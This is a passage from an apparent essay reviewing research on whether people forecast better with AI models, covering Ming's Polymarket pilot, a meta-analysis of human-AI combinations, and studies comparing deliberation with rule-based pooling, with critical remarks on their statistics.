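GPT-4-Turbo is now three years old. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a similar test with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as well as GPT-4o and two small open models. The pilot had 78 people from Berkeley, California, in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other 14 each had one of the four models. Each team received 10 of 30 live Polymarket questions, and each member entered an individual forecast.

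Ming then sorted the 42 people who had a model by how they used it. The Brier scores below leave out one person from the group without AI.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to confirm a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
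| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people who had a model averaged about 0.136, barely better than people without one and far worse than the models alone. The nine who argued with the model did about as well as the market. Those who used it to back up a guess they had already made did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming's summary describes the largest group as matching the model, but their score was nearly twice as bad as the models' average.

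The nine successful people scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking, and Ming argues that these traits matter more than raw intelligence when people work with AI. Among everyone who had a model, only perspective-taking significantly predicted accuracy (p = 0.04). Ming tested several traits, so one such result could easily be chance.

A larger problem is that the nine people could come from as few as three teams, and teammates discussed the questions, so they are not nine independent cases. Another is that Ming assigned the styles afterwards, so arguing with the model may simply be something good forecasters do. The paper also doesn't say whether participants could look up the live market price, which would be the easiest way to score like the market.

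The scores look odd. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score of −0.005, but a Brier score is a squared error and can't be negative. The interval for people without a model implies that their scores varied by only about 0.009. People who always answered 82% and were right 82% of the time would have the same average score, but over ten questions luck alone would make their scores vary by roughly 0.08. Ming acknowledges the low variation and is preparing a larger, preregistered replication. For now, the pilot is better evidence that people use models in different ways than of how much each way helps.

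Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Nine of them (30%) reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of the main group. People who would otherwise have copied an answer dropped to about the accuracy of people without AI, and nearly everyone disliked the model.

### When the combination beats its better member

Ming's average result is typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, and the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations.

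| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

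AI usually helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This was also true for decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and these tasks are the closest to yes-or-no forecasting. Picking the better of the two after seeing the scores slightly overstates its advantage, though probably not by enough to explain the larger losses.

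The last two rows suggest that good judges of a subject are also good judges of advice about it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and people with its advice 90%. The people who knew birds could apparently tell which of the AI's answers to ignore.

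For forecasting, the crucial question is therefore whether the person or the AI system is stronger, and the answer is changing quickly. On Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI systems trailed ten professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap has shrunk to 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system. An ordinary person who consults a top system is now probably the weaker partner, though a professional may not be. Vaccaro and colleagues found the biggest losses when the person was the weaker partner.

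#### Feedback and other conditions

The poor results may partly reflect how researchers ran the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers during the task. Combinations did better in those conditions by an estimated 0.34 standard deviations, though the interval just included zero. When the AI explained its answers and people also got feedback, combinations tended to beat the better of the person or the AI alone, but when people got explanations without feedback, combinations did clearly worse.

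None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could be responsible. If feedback is responsible, it is hard to get in forecasting. Participants in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment had to wait more than five weeks for the answers, and Berger, Burton and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* describes machines as strong on structured tasks with plenty of data and weaker in complex, uncertain or data-poor fields, where human judgment still matters. How well a combination works also depends on how much people trust the machine and how correlated the forecasts are. The review identifies gaps in research on trust, correlation and how people and machines can keep learning from each other.

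*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail experiment in which Revilla and colleagues found that automated demand forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short, while human adjustments helped when demand was stable and the horizon long. This seems to contradict the point about uncertainty, but the two kinds of uncertainty are probably different. Daily sales can vary widely even when a shop has years of data, and people who react to each change, like Pennings's chasers, add error. A one-off political event is uncertain partly because there is little data, and someone who knows the people involved may have useful information.

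### Keeping forecasts apart or talking them through

The best evidence for combining independent judgments by a rule comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Only one task, predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, was a forecast. The paper compared giving people the AI's answer as advice with a rule in which a person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

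The rule was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference comes from the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. In a typical 100 cases, they disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those. The rates that Berger, Analytis and colleagues report imply the following numbers of correct answers.

| How to settle the disagreement | Where the AI is right (21) | Where the AI is wrong (13) | Total |
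|---|---|---|---|
| The first person decides after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person decides without seeing it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always follow the AI | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

People who saw the AI's answer mostly stuck to their own, so they rejected some bad advice but even more good advice. The second person, who broke ties, had no earlier answer to defend. But following the AI every time would have done as well as the tie-break, without a second person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tested the same rule on several datasets, including one from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The rule consistently did better than a majority vote of three people but worse than the machine alone.

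Unlike a vote, an average can give a weaker forecaster a small weight. Weak language models improved outside forecasts that were more accurate than their own in this way, though they helped less if they saw those forecasts first. People may be no better than the models at combining advice in their heads. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), they prefer to pick one opinion from several and rarely beat the simple average.

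In other fields, combining human and AI judgments by a fixed rule can be more accurate than using either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone because the two made systematically different errors.

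The argument for interaction is that a person can give a model information it lacks, or learn that their forecasts differ because the model used an outdated figure. A fixed rule for combining their forecasts can't do either. Teams in the Good Judgment Project became more accurate by talking, and Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, point to an even stronger effect in human crowds. When small groups each agree on an estimate, the average of the groups' estimates beats the average of the same number of independent estimates. They found that language models also gain from deliberation, but only if the group contains different models.

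There is less evidence that interaction helps people working with AI, and it comes mainly from Ming's nine forecasters and the correlation between feedback and better results. Chakravorti and colleagues tested an intermediate case, a market in which people traded alongside trained software agents on whether 30 published findings would replicate. The traders kept their own opinions but could all see the price. The mixed market matched or beat a market of agents alone in most of the six fields, but did worse in marketing and education. With only five findings per field, one surprising replication could reverse a field's result.

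Both approaches are possible if people write down a forecast before they open the assistant. In the lamp example, each of the 20 people could then consult the model and act on a revised forecast with an expected squared error of 26. A manager who kept their original forecasts could pool them with the model's, giving the model a weight of 12%, for an expected squared error of 4.4.
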